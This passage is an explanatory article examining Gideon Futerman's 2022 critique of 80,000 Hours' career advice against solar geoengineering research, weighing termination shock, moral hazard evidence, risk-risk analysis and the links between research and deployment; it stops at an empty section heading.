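# Gideon Futerman's critique of 80,000 Hours' advice on solar geoengineering

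## What 80,000 Hours advised and how the critique came about

In August 2022 Gideon Futerman, who researches solar geoengineering (proposed ways to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight), published a critique of two short passages in an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The article was a problem profile assessing climate change as an issue to work on, though some descriptions of the critique call the article a "career profile" on solar geoengineering. The two passages steered readers away from solar geoengineering, and Futerman argued that neither the article's sources nor the wider literature supported such firm advice. He posted the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can.

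### 80,000 Hours and its problem profiles

80,000 Hours advises people who want to do a lot of good with their careers. It publishes articles, runs a podcast and a job board, and offers one-to-one advice. Each of its problem profiles assesses one world problem and suggests how readers could work on it. Benjamin Hilton wrote the profile at issue, *Climate change*, which was published in May 2022. It rates the problem on scale, neglectedness (how little others already do about it) and solvability.

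The standard throughout is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Hilton guesses that climate change has less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing extinction directly, and that its indirect contribution, for example through war between great powers, is at most about 1 in 10,000. The profile therefore tells most readers that they could do more good by working on pandemics or nuclear war, then advises those who will work on climate change anyway. These figures also affect how the disputed passages read, because if "the risks from climate change" means extinction risk, a technology with only a small extinction risk could exceed it.

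Advice like this is influential because its readers are usually not specialists. Someone choosing between fields at 22 is unlikely to read the literature on each, and advice against a field can stop them from ever considering it. Futerman wrote that people in EA often treat 80,000 Hours' positions as "accepted wisdom". There is some support for this, since organisers of an introductory EA course set the climate profile as reading for the fourth week. This shows that the article reached newcomers, but not that a few sentences on solar geoengineering changed anyone's plans.

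### Solar geoengineering and carbon removal

According to Giving Green's *Advancing Solar Radiation Management Governance*, the most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Volcanic eruptions can cool the planet in a similar way. Open Philanthropy's *Geoengineering Research* (2013), a report by a grant-making organisation close to EA, notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered the global mean temperature of the following year by about 0.5°C. Another proposal is for ships to spray fine salt mist into low clouds over the ocean to brighten them. Neither method removes carbon dioxide, which would continue to trap heat and acidify the oceans. The cooling would therefore last only as long as somebody kept renewing it, and a sudden stop would let the masked warming return quickly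 (termination shock). Carbon removal addresses the cause of the warming by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for instance with chemical processes or by locking up the carbon in plant matter. Open Philanthropy judged it likely to be less risky than solar geoengineering, but slower and more expensive.

### The disputed passages

Hilton's profile discusses solar geoengineering in two places. The first passage, which is about how climate change might destabilise societies, gives it as an example of a destabilising technology that fear of catastrophe could drive people to develop. The second is among the recommended kinds of work, under the heading "Research into carbon removal technology (but not solar geoengineering)". Together, the passages make six claims.

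1. Experiments on a global scale would be "near impossible", so nobody could verify the safety of the technology before using it.
2. "Technology to change the weather" could lead to conflict between or within states, over induced droughts or rainfall for example.
3. The "unprecedented scale" of the intervention is a potential risk to humanity in itself.
4. Once in use, solar geoengineering "can't be left untended without disastrous effects".
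5. These risks "could be larger than the risks from climate change itself".
6. It is therefore "potentially harmful to do work that could advance solar geoengineering", and the heading leaves the field out of the research that readers should consider.

Claims 1 and 2 come from the earlier passage and the rest from the later one. Claims 5 and 6 are hedged ("could", "potentially"), but the heading is not, and a reader who skims will take the advice from the heading. The text under it also says that geoengineering research "of all kinds" happens mainly in academia and names a programme at Oxford, which is odd after a warning against one of those kinds.

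### What 80,000 Hours had said before

Futerman concedes that this advice is "at least more conservative" than the organisation's previous position. The record supports this, although the position changed more gradually than he suggests.

80,000 Hours' *New report* (2016) announced an earlier climate profile, on extreme risks, in May 2016. One option it listed for readers was academic research into whether geoengineering might mitigate those risks. The profile drew mostly on three Open Philanthropy reports, including a 2013 report on geoengineering. The 2013 report argued that research would help policymakers whether or not stratospheric injection worked. If it didn't work, or did more harm than good, they would know before an emergency tempted them to try it. Open Philanthropy could find only about $11 million a year of funding for such research worldwide.

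The same investigation also raised the worry behind claim 6. Karnofsky (2013) summarised it for donors in *Geoengineering Research* and wrote that funding research could conceivably do major harm, because policymakers might come to see the technology as a more viable option. Some experts the investigators consulted were ambivalent for that reason and because attention to geoengineering might make cutting emissions look less important. Karnofsky paused the investigation without a firm view on geoengineering research, and 80,000 Hours relied on that investigation when it listed such research as an option in 2016.

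Others in and around EA held similar views for some years. Open Philanthropy (2017) made a grant to Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme. According to the EA reference entry *Climate change*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) recommended funding research into safe geoengineering technologies and their governance. 80,000 Hours itself had begun to say less about geoengineering. When Duda and Koehler (2020) revised the profile in *Climate change (extreme risks)*, their summary recommended research into "strategies for mitigating the worst effects" of warming and no longer named geoengineering.

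In March 2021, Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed Kelly Wanser on the organisation's podcast. Wanser runs SilverLining, a non-profit that lobbies for research into cooling the climate, and the interview was friendly to the field. Wiblin was sceptical of the moral hazard objection, the fear that talk of a technical remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and complained that people who raise it hardly ever try to measure the effect. He also called it "a suspicious style of argument" to say that knowing more would be dangerous, though he allowed that this is sometimes true.

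The best argument against research that Wiblin had found came from John Halstead, a climate researcher who had once been more favourable to it. Halstead argued that nobody is likely to want solar geoengineering for 30 to 50 years, because it will seem riskier than climate change until warming reaches three or four degrees. He thought research would take about ten years, so it could start in 20 or 30 years, and waiting would avoid producing knowledge that someone could use too early or turn into a weapon. Wanser answered that the delay would sacrifice the people whom climate change harms first, and cited a prediction that a billion people would lose their homes in that period. Wiblin thought the disagreement was mainly about whether using the technology within 10 or 20 years could plausibly be wise.

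This argument differs from the one in the 2022 profile. Halstead objected to the timing of research, while Hilton's stated reason is the size of the risks. However, Halstead is one of four people Hilton thanks for comments on the profile, so the case for waiting may have influenced it in ways the text does not show.

The podcast also had a careers segment, in which Wanser invited applications from communications and legislative specialists. Although an interview is not an institutional recommendation, a listener in 2021 would have thought solar geoengineering was a field worth considering. A reader of the profile 14 months later would not have had that impression.

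The last item before the profile is 80,000 Hours' October 2021 career review, *Research & advocacy promoting impactful climate solutions*. It suggests policy work, advocacy for neglected technologies such as nuclear and geothermal energy, and research on extreme climate risks. It does not suggest work on solar geoengineering, though its reading list links to the Wanser interview. The evidence is weaker than for the other items because 80,000 Hours has updated the page with later interviews and may have changed the text as well.

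80,000 Hours first named this research as an option, then said little about it in its written advice for several years, and later warned readers against it. Hilton mentioned in replying to Futerman that reviewers of the profile had suggested the organisation stop recommending work in the area, which supports this account. 80,000 Hours did not tell readers in either of the disputed passages that its advice had changed.

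### Futerman and the post

In 2022 Futerman was a summer research fellow at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and lead researcher of the RESILIENCER Project. Futerman had founded the project to study how solar geoengineering relates to existential risk, and had also worked on a report about low-impact experiments in the field.

Researchers can gain colleagues, and perhaps money and standing, when an influential adviser recommends their field. Futerman had a more direct interest. The post ends by proposing that 80,000 Hours encourage suitable readers to do "meta-research", Futerman's word for research into which kinds of solar geoengineering research, if any, would reduce existential risk. RESILIENCER works on this question, and Futerman discloses this connection in the post. The connection is a reason to check how Futerman uses the literature, particularly where the post moves from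 criticism to recommendation. It matters much less for the complaint that Hilton's citations do not support Hilton's claims, because anyone can look up the citations.

Futerman objects to the confidence of 80,000 Hours' advice, but admits that anyone's summary of the subject in a few lines would invite a critique as long as the post. Futerman does not argue for using solar geoengineering "now, or ever", and allows that it may always be too dangerous. Futerman also does not back any particular research programme or take a side on outdoor experiments, and accepts that much research in the field may increase existential risk. Futerman holds that solar geoengineering cannot replace cutting emissions, adapting to warming or removing carbon.

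The post raises seven issues, starting with terminology. Futerman then argues that claim 5 compares two sets of risks without evidence, when the subject needs a risk-risk analysis, which weighs the risks of acting against those of not acting. Futerman also questions whether solar geoengineering is less precedented than severe warming (claim 3) and asks in what circumstances termination shock could happen (claim 4). Futerman objects to claim 6 because studying a technology is not the same as advancing it. The sixth issue is what the profile omits, chiefly the dangers of not doing research, the chance that solar geoengineering might reduce conflict as well as cause it (claim 2), and marginal impact, the difference one more person makes given what others are already doing. Finally, Futerman faults the profile for sorting risks into direct and indirect ones, which in practice misses dangers from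 several stresses acting together. The post does not address claim 1, on testing, separately.

### The objections to terminology

The weakest of Futerman's three complaints about Hilton's vocabulary is that the profile calls carbon removal a form of geoengineering. Futerman grants that this is not strictly wrong, but says that specialists increasingly keep the two apart, as does the primer on carbon removal that the profile links to. The broader usage was respectable, however. *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement* (Lawrence, Schäfer and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2018) put carbon dioxide removal under "climate geoengineering", as Open Philanthropy had done in 2013. Hilton also separates carbon removal from solar geoengineering in the next sentence, so the label should not have misled anyone.

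The complaint about carbon capture and storage is sound. Hilton gives it as an example of carbon removal technology, but it usually traps carbon dioxide from concentrated sources such as power station chimneys, which prevents new emissions rather than removing carbon dioxide already in the air. (Burning plant matter for energy and storing the resulting gas can count as removal, because the plants took the carbon from the air as they grew.) The mistake has some practical importance in careers advice, because a reader who went into carbon capture to reverse past emissions would, in most jobs, be preventing new ones instead.

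Claim 2 also uses the phrase "technology to change the weather". Weather modification usually means seeding clouds to bring rain or snow to a particular area. On the podcast, Wanser described such programmes in China, Colorado and the United Arab Emirates, and said that the mechanism is similar to the proposals for cooling the planet but not the same. Futerman is right that the profile conflates the two. The concern about conflict still partly holds, though, because solar geoengineering could change rainfall as a side effect. Open Philanthropy's report cites models in which it leads to droughts in some places, and work suggesting that it might weaken the Asian monsoon. A government whose harvest failed could blame whoever was running the programme, even if nobody had meant to change its weather.

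## Checking the claim that solar geoengineering could be worse than climate change

Hilton's warning depends on the claim that the risks of solar geoengineering "could be larger than the risks from climate change itself". Futerman checked this claim first against the only source Hilton cites in the passage, then against the wider literature on catastrophic risk.

### The cited paper

Hilton links to Halstead (2018), *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, when mentioning disastrous effects if the technology is left untended. Hilton gives two reasons for concern, the unprecedented scale of the intervention and termination shock, and Futerman says that Halstead supports neither. Futerman is plainly right about termination shock, because Halstead calls the risk "overstated" in the abstract. As for scale, Futerman quotes Halstead as writing that the unknown environmental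 existential risks of stratospheric injection are "negligible". The paper explains what termination shock is, but Halstead disagrees with the point Hilton cites it to support.

Halstead was more worried about war. In *Climate change geoengineering and existential risk*, a forum post announcing the paper, Halstead explained that states would have to agree on the technology for decades, perhaps a century, even though it would affect their climates differently. The resulting grievances, Halstead wrote, could raise tension between them. Halstead thought that stratospheric injection could also prevent some conflicts by preventing extreme warming, and found the net effect very hard to quantify. The paper ends with a tentative case for research, starting with governance and security.

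Hilton could have cited Halstead for the danger of conflict discussed earlier in the profile. That would have supported the narrower claim that solar geoengineering might cause wars whose probability nobody can estimate well.

The paper also shows how much the comparison depends on the figure for climate change. Halstead put the environmental existential risk of climate change between less than 1% and 3.5%, and thought stratospheric injection would eliminate it. Hilton's guesses come to about 1 in 10,000 at most. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is large. If solar geoengineering added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that permanently ended civilisation, it would be worse than climate change on Hilton's figures and much better on a figure of 1%. Hilton's claim is therefore easier to defend on the profile's own numbers than Futerman allows, though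 Hilton does not make that argument.

### What a comparison would need

Almost any large intervention "could" be worse than the problem it addresses. Futerman infers that Hilton is relying on a stronger claim, not stated in the profile, that the probability of solar geoengineering being worse than climate change is unacceptably large. The advice does need such a claim, although the probability would not have to be high. Someone whose main concern is extinction might reasonably act on a 5% chance that solar geoengineering would be worse. But Hilton gives no estimate of the probability and no argument that would let a reader make one.

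Futerman also considers whether Hilton meant that any risk from research is enough to rule it out. This seems unlikely, because 80,000 Hours recommends research into how AI systems work internally, which might also help make those systems more powerful.

Futerman wants a risk-risk analysis instead. Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues explain the method in *Solar Radiation Modification* (2022), a report for the Carnegie Climate Governance Initiative. Analysts start with the target risk, which is the one a policy is meant to reduce. They then list the countervailing risks the policy would create and any side benefits, and compare all of these by size, likelihood, timing and who bears them. One of the report's examples is the airbag, which protected adults in crashes but at first raised the risk of death for children. For solar geoengineering, analysts would compare a world that uses it alongside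 emissions cuts, carbon removal and adaptation with a world that uses only those three.

A related idea is symmetric precaution, which means being as careful about the dangers of rejecting a technology as about the dangers of using it. Felgenhauer and colleagues point out that ordinary precaution can support deploying solar geoengineering if it is applied to climate change, or preventing deployment if it is applied to new technologies. In *Geoengineering*, a November 2021 editorial in *Science*, Parson complained that opponents frame valid concerns so that rejecting research becomes an axiom rather than a conclusion from evidence.

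Taken literally, Hilton's sentence compares the wrong quantities. Solar geoengineering would leave some climate risk in place, so its own risks should be compared with the reduction in climate risk, not the whole of it. As an invented example, if climate change alone carried 10 units of risk, and solar geoengineering cut this to 4 but added 7 of its own, the total would rise to 11, even though 7 is less than 10. Solar geoengineering could therefore make the world more dangerous without being "worse than climate change". This helps Hilton's conclusion, but a proper analysis also has to estimate how much climate risk the technology would remove, which the profile never discusses.

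Futerman reads Felgenhauer and colleagues as suggesting that most risks "push the other way". This is fair for physical climate hazards. They expect stratospheric injection to reduce extreme heat and rainfall, slow the melting of Arctic sea ice and limit sea level rise. But it could also delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 25 to 50 years and provoke conflict. They rank changes in regional rainfall, especially in the Asian monsoon, among the most serious side effects, but call this ranking their own "speculative estimates".

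They also do not know how fast the side effects would grow with heavier use. If the side effects grow faster than the cooling, a small programme could reduce total risk while a large one increased it. They think the safest level may be low to intermediate. In a summary of the report, *Would solar radiation modification increase or decrease overall risk?*, they call their findings preliminary and list the relationship between cooling and side effects as a high priority for research.

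The report is also limited for Hilton's purposes because it measures success largely by the United Nations' development goals, such as reducing hunger and poverty. A technology could do well on those measures and still add a small chance of human extinction. Futerman does not mention this limitation.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, come closer to Hilton's standard. They study how stratospheric injection might contribute to global catastrophic risk, which they define as a plausible loss of 10–25% of the world's population together with disruption to a critical global system. They conclude that a small, well-coordinated programme would add negligible risk, but that relying heavily on the technology looks imprudent for now. However, they examine only one side of the comparison, and they call the question of whether stratospheric injection would be worse than climate change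 "largely unanswerable" at present. Futerman is right that their paper cannot justify Hilton's confidence, but it does not support the opposite view either.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. Legal Planet's *Comparing the risks of climate change and geoengineering* (2023) notes that it is very uncertain whether geoengineering could prevent climate tipping points, and that pursuing it might trigger a nuclear conflict. Researchers were still proposing ways to structure the comparison in 2025, in *Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* and in Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk's *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*.

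### The volcanic precedent

Futerman responds to the point about unprecedented scale by arguing that volcanoes have already cooled the planet in a similar way during human civilisation. He puts the cooling after Pinatubo at roughly 1 K (1°C), about twice Open Philanthropy's figure. Felgenhauer and colleagues give 0.3–0.5°C over the two years after the eruption, a range they take from a 2002 study by Soden and colleagues that Futerman also cites.

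With the correction, a programme that masked half a degree of warming would still be within the range of Pinatubo's cooling, but one that masked a full degree would not. Duration is a bigger problem, because Pinatubo's effect faded within a few years and a programme might run for decades, a difference Futerman acknowledges. Because the oceans respond slowly, the eruption also caused less cooling than the same aerosol layer would if somebody maintained it. Pinatubo is good evidence about what happens when some 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide enter the stratosphere once, but much weaker evidence about living under a permanent layer.

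Futerman's main argument does not depend on the 1 K figure, though. Severe warming would also be outside the experience of any civilisation, and a world with solar geoengineering might be closer to today's climate than a much hotter world without it. If so, the geoengineered world should have fewer unknown dangers. The evidence that its climate would be closer to today's is stronger for temperature than for rainfall. According to Felgenhauer and colleagues, offsetting all the warming would weaken the global water cycle, although offsetting about half might avoid this.

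Tang and Kemp are less reassured by the evidence from volcanic eruptions, because a programme might use different particles and would act on ecosystems that warming and other human pressures had already altered. But they find no mechanism by which the direct ecological effects would cause a global catastrophe, and they consider such a catastrophe highly unlikely.

The profile refers to the "unprecedented scale of the intervention", which Futerman misquotes as its "unprecedented nature". Hilton's phrase can also be read politically. No eruption is a precedent for governments jointly managing the world's temperature for several decades, and Tang and Kemp doubt that governments could do it well enough to avoid the worst risks. Futerman's argument weakens only the physical version of the objection.

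### When termination shock could happen

Termination shock is possible because the injected particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, while the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. If injections stopped, warming that would have taken decades could arrive much faster, leaving people and ecosystems little chance to adapt.

Futerman takes the conditions for termination shock from Parker and Irvine (2018), *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*. The programme must be masking a lot of warming, stop suddenly, and stay stopped for many months or longer. Parker and Irvine give rough numbers for each condition. They suggest that an extra 0.2°C of warming per decade could count as a shock. About half of the eventual warming appears in the first decade after a sudden stop, so the programme would need to be masking around 0.4°C to cause a shock. A larger programme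 could still end safely if its operators phased it out over about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

The third condition matters most for the likelihood of a shock. If injections stopped, roughly 92% of the sulphate particles in the stratosphere would remain after a month, half after a little over eight months, and 37% after a year. The oceans would delay the warming further. Operators would therefore have at least several months to repair their aircraft or hand the task to another country. Brightened clouds would lose their effect in days, so operators using that method would have only weeks. A more recent explainer, SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, gives a figure of a year or two for restarting a large programme.

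Parker and Irvine argue that somebody would probably use this time to resume the programme, since many countries could afford to. On their assumptions, the world economy would have to shrink by over 90% before the programme cost more than 1% of what the 20 largest economies still produced. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. A government that wanted to end the programme abruptly would also have to stop every other capable country from continuing it. Parker and Irvine admit that, for the same reason, poor countries harmed by the programme might be unable to stop it.

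Hilton's warning about leaving solar geoengineering untended is broadly true of a large programme but wrong about a small one. It also leaves out how likely a large programme is to be left untended, the question Parker and Irvine set out to answer.

Their reassurance has limits. They acknowledge that countries might not build the backup systems that would make a programme robust. Tang and Kemp think they expect governments to act too rationally in a crisis. Their example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when countries failed to produce three billion extra vaccine doses that would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion. Tang and Kemp add that governments are most likely to turn to solar geoengineering in an emergency, when there is a lot of warming to mask.

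### Double catastrophe and nuclear winter

Both sides agree that a true global catastrophe could end a solar geoengineering programme. Baum and colleagues (2013) called the result a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic destroys the capacity to continue and the survivors then face rapid warming. Parker and Irvine relate the argument that this warming could conceivably turn a disaster into an extinction, and respond that losing farming or healthcare would also make any catastrophe worse. That is true, but unlike farming, solar geoengineering is something people can still decide not to depend on.

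Estimates of how likely such a catastrophe is vary widely. Tang and Kemp cite one model in which the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year. If that were correct and stayed constant, the chance over a 50-year programme would be about 36%. For an extreme solar storm, which could disable aircraft and power grids for months, the estimates they cite range from 0.46% to 20.3% over roughly a decade.

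Futerman accepts that double catastrophe is a real danger but questions whether this applies to nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and cause a nuclear winter, cooling the Earth just as the sulphate was disappearing. Futerman gives e-folding times of 4.6 years for soot and 1 year for sulphate, and estimates that after a year the overall change would be no larger with solar geoengineering than without it, and perhaps smaller. Futerman says to take this with "a massive pinch of salt".

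An example makes the estimate easier to check. The values are invented: solar geoengineering masks 2 watts per square metre (W/m²) of warming, the soot initially causes 10 W/m² of cooling, and all injections stop on the day of the war. After *t* years, the change from the pre-war energy balance is

−10e^(−*t*/4.6) + 2(1 − e^(−*t*)).

The first term is the remaining cooling from soot, and the second is the lost cooling from sulphate. Without solar geoengineering, only the first term applies.

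| Years after the war | Without solar geoengineering (W/m²) | With solar geoengineering (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 1 | −8.0 | −6.8 |
| 3 | −5.2 | −3.3 |
| 7.4 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| 15 | −0.4 | +1.6 |

Futerman's claim about the first year holds, since the change is −6.8 W/m² with solar geoengineering and −8.0 W/m² without it. With solar geoengineering, however, the change becomes positive after about 7.4 years, when the masked warming starts to appear. The soot delays the termination shock but doesn't prevent it. Heavier masking would shorten the delay, to about 4.3 years for 4 W/m² of masking. Survivors would then face a hotter climate than any they had known, whereas without solar geoengineering they would return to roughly the climate they had before the war.

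The first year is also less favourable than the table suggests, because each column measures change from a different starting point. With the same greenhouse gases, the geoengineered world starts with 2 W/m² of sulphate cooling. About 0.7 W/m² of that would remain after a year, in addition to the cooling from soot, so its nuclear winter would be slightly deeper. Futerman notes that the total cooling would be greater but gives more weight to the change. The depth of the cold might matter more to a farmer growing food that year.

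The delay could still help, because seven years is much longer than the few months that Parker and Irvine allow, and a society that had partly recovered might resume the injections or adapt. Tang and Kemp doubt this because they expect damaged equipment, urgent competing needs and little trust between states. The argument also applies only to catastrophes that cool the planet for several years. A pandemic or solar storm would produce no soot, so warming would begin without the delay. Futerman suggests that research could make a programme more resistant to solar storms, which is a reason to study the danger but does not reduce the current danger.

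### Risks that act together

Futerman concedes that every risk is in principle either direct or indirect, but objects to sorting risks this way in practice. An analyst who looks for one extreme event at a time can miss a systemic risk, in which failures spread from one system to another. For example, a change in rainfall might reduce harvests, raise food prices and set off violence in countries with weak governments. An analyst can also miss a latent risk, which stays dormant until something else goes wrong. Termination shock is the clearest example, and Tang and Kemp consider latent risk the largest concern about stratospheric injection.

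Felgenhauer and colleagues describe a related problem. If injected particles heated the stratosphere more than expected, they could affect ozone, air circulation and surface temperature at once. An analyst who estimated each effect separately could badly misjudge the chance of an extreme outcome.

The objection is a sound criticism of method, but it does not show that Hilton overstated the danger. Futerman acknowledges this, noting that solar geoengineering might make a collapse of civilisation less likely by easing climate stress, but might also make recovery harder. The existential risk from collapse is the chance of a collapse multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers. If solar geoengineering cut the first by a fifth and raised the second by half, the risk would rise by 20%. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. But Tang and Kemp's main worry, a shock that hits an already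 devastated civilisation, matters more to someone concerned with existential risk than to someone counting ordinary climate damage. The framework Futerman recommends may therefore give Hilton a better argument for caution than any in the profile.

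## Checking the step from risk to career advice

Suppose Hilton is right that solar geoengineering could turn out worse than the warming it offsets. Someone choosing a career would still need to know whether working in the field makes that outcome more or less likely. Hilton steers most readers towards pandemics and nuclear war because those are dangerous, so danger alone can't be a reason to stay away. The advice needs the further premise that people who enter the field will mostly help bring the technology into use.

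### Research and advancement

The heading in the 80,000 Hours profile excludes research on solar geoengineering, but the text below it warns only against work that "could advance" the technology. Hilton later confirmed that he intended the narrower meaning. Futerman objects that much of the research in the field doesn't give anyone a better way to cool the planet.

Futerman's examples include a study of how solar geoengineering could shift malaria risk among developing countries, and the academic case for an international agreement not to use the technology. Attribution research would help establish whether a programme had caused a particular drought, which might stop a government from wrongly blaming its neighbour. The climate scientist Alan Robock published a list of 20 reasons why geoengineering may be a bad idea, and has also helped model its effects on rainfall. But an engineer who designs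 better particles or a high-altitude aircraft makes deployment easier, whatever their motives.

Much of the field lies between these cases. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, in Physics Today, reports that the vast majority of research so far has been computer modelling, some of which compares deployment strategies. A model that shows which strategy disturbs rainfall least is useful both for assessing the risks and for planning a programme. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) works back from a decision on whether to use stratospheric aerosol injection or rule it out, and sets out 45 research activities. Much of that work would be needed for either answer. Even measurement may depend on engineering. Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could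 help to build the measuring tools that any decision would require.

Futerman's suggestion of making a programme resistant to solar storms shows the difficulty. He doubts that such research would make deployment more likely, but it would weaken one of the main arguments against a large programme, which might make a government more willing to start one. Suppose deployment would be harmful on balance and has a 20% chance of happening. Research that made it 30% less harmful would cut the expected harm by 30% if that chance stayed the same. If the research also raised the chance to 30% by reassuring governments, the expected harm would rise by 5% (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.2 before).

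The heading is therefore too broad, because it rules out work on bans and side effects as well as work on aircraft. But a reader could not always tell in advance which side of Futerman's distinction a project would fall on.

### How research could lead to deployment

Futerman accepts that research and deployment have significant links, and says treating research as neutral is dangerous in most cases. *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* describes several of these links. Research can lower the cost of a technology, make the idea seem normal to officials and the public, and create lobby groups with an interest in continuing. People who have already spent money on the technology may also be reluctant to stop. The paper's conclusion is that dismissing the slippery slope may be premature even if its causes are unclear, because the stakes are so high.

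The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, makes a related argument about lock-in in a primer for European policymakers. It warns that growing funding and attention could commit climate policy to a technological path that might last for centuries. It also criticises the risk-risk framing that Futerman favours, arguing that people who use it often present technology as the only possible response to climate breakdown. It cites carbon capture and storage as a precedent, saying that it delayed emissions cuts and then worked badly. Futerman answers that failing to do research also creates lock-in. This is plausible, because a government without experts when an emergency came could not train them quickly.

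Outdoor experiments attract the most opposition. Sceptics quoted in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) fear that such experiments could lead to billionaires or single countries using hazardous technology without public agreement. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) adds that no experiment smaller than full deployment can give complete answers, though politicians can still use one to build support. This argument resembles Hilton's point that global experiments are "near impossible", and is a better reason to avoid outdoor trials than to avoid research in general, since studies of governance do not need experiments.

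The historical record suggests that research does not easily lead to deployment. Gruener dates the first papers on reflecting sunlight to the 1960s, and six decades later no government runs a programme to do it. Opponents have also stopped projects that were under way, such as a University of Washington cloud brightening experiment that a city council shut down. However, for most of that period the field was too small to have much of a lobby.

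The clearest recent evidence on the other side is Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company founded by researchers in 2023 to develop reflective particles for profit. According to SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*, Stardust works with university researchers in several countries and pays at least some of them. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, from a group that campaigns against the technology, reports a growing number of research projects that prepare for deployment. These facts make it harder to assume that research will stay in universities, though neither shows that earlier academic work caused the company's founding.

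Futerman also makes a weaker argument. He writes that nobody can predict whether a given piece of research will make deployment more likely, and that the opposite seems "equally plausible", so uncertainty is no argument against research. He gives no reason to think the two outcomes are equally likely. Falling costs and new lobby groups would make deployment more likely, while a discovery that the side effects were worse than expected would make it less likely. The balance depends on the kind of research, which is Futerman's better point.

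### Moral hazard

Research could also do harm even if nobody ever used the technology, by making emissions cuts look less urgent. Futerman wrote in 2022 that experiments had not supported this fear very well for individuals, and later studies mostly support him. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested both what people said and what they did with real money, and found no statistically significant effect. An equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is small enough to ignore, also supported a null result. Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, ran an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people. Mentioning solar geoengineering did not change their willingness to support an environmental charity, except when the messengers and framings were extreme.

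Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans for *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*. They randomly assigned people to read about stratospheric injection, about cutting emissions, about both or about neither, then asked their views on eight climate policies. None of the messages changed average support by a statistically significant amount. People who read only about stratospheric injection became more concerned about global warming, perhaps because a proposal to spray acid into the sky makes the problem seem serious.

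These experiments are all limited because most participants saw just one fairly balanced message. Antoan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a very optimistic description did reduce support for cutting emissions, while a more moderate one did not. An oil company or a politician looking for an excuse not to cut emissions would presumably choose the optimistic version.

The experiments are also weak evidence about how governments and investors would respond. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) models an economy in which everyone expects somebody to use solar geoengineering once warming gets bad enough. In the main scenario, this expectation lowers the best carbon tax today by about 3.4% and raises the value of fossil fuel firms by 6.5%. The lower tax is rational in the model because each tonne of carbon is expected to do less damage, and overall welfare is still higher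 with the technology than without it. The effect comes from the prospect of use, so research would add to it only by making use seem more likely. Moral hazard is therefore a reason for researchers to present their work carefully, but a weak reason to tell people not to do the research.

### The cost of abstaining

Futerman thinks the profile's most serious omission is the dangers of not doing research. A government might deploy the technology without understanding its risks. Countries might feel less pressure to agree on rules, and nobody would have designed a programme that could survive a global catastrophe. Or the technology might be unavailable when it could have greatly reduced existential risk.

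The first of these dangers matters most if somebody is likely to act regardless. Hartzmark and Shue argue that a poor country facing millions of deaths from heat or floods could have the means and motive to deploy solar geoengineering. They conclude that people who expect it to be catastrophic have a strong reason to support research, because the only thing that could dissuade such a country is evidence that deployment would hurt it more than continued warming. However, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If that is right, ignorance is less dangerous, because several governments would probably have to agree before any large deployment.

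Research also helps only if decision-makers listen to it. Futerman acknowledges this, citing how some leaders treated experts during the Covid-19 pandemic. There is now more direct evidence in *Who decides?* (2026), published by ARIA, a research funder backed by the British government. It describes two studies led by the Centre for Future Generations on how decisions about deployment might play out. Politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive the simulated negotiations, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts. Real negotiations could go differently, but the result counts against the hope that better science alone would prevent reckless use.

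The case is stronger for increasing the number of countries with their own experts, because their governments would not have to rely on richer countries to tell them how solar geoengineering might affect the monsoon. Futerman suggests that research could help more governments take part in negotiations, and cites the Degrees Initiative, a non-profit that funds researchers in developing countries. By August 2025 it had funded more than 50 published papers, including the first from a fund for social and political research (The Degrees Initiative, 2025).

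Halstead's case for waiting, which Wiblin raised on the podcast, is the best reply to all of this. If nobody will want the technology for 30 to 50 years, pausing for two decades would do little harm. But recent events make that forecast look less secure. Geoengineering Monitor reports that Stardust planned to release its particles from aircraft at about 18 kilometres, starting in 2026. Field trials are a long way from cooling the planet, and a company's plans are weak evidence of what governments will want. However, the plans suggest that others may not wait even if cautious researchers do.

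Futerman's list describes what would be lost if the whole field stopped. A single reader of 80,000 Hours who stays out of the field causes only a small part of that loss and avoids a similarly small part of any harm. The size of that part depends on who else is working on the problem.

### The size of the field in 2022 and now

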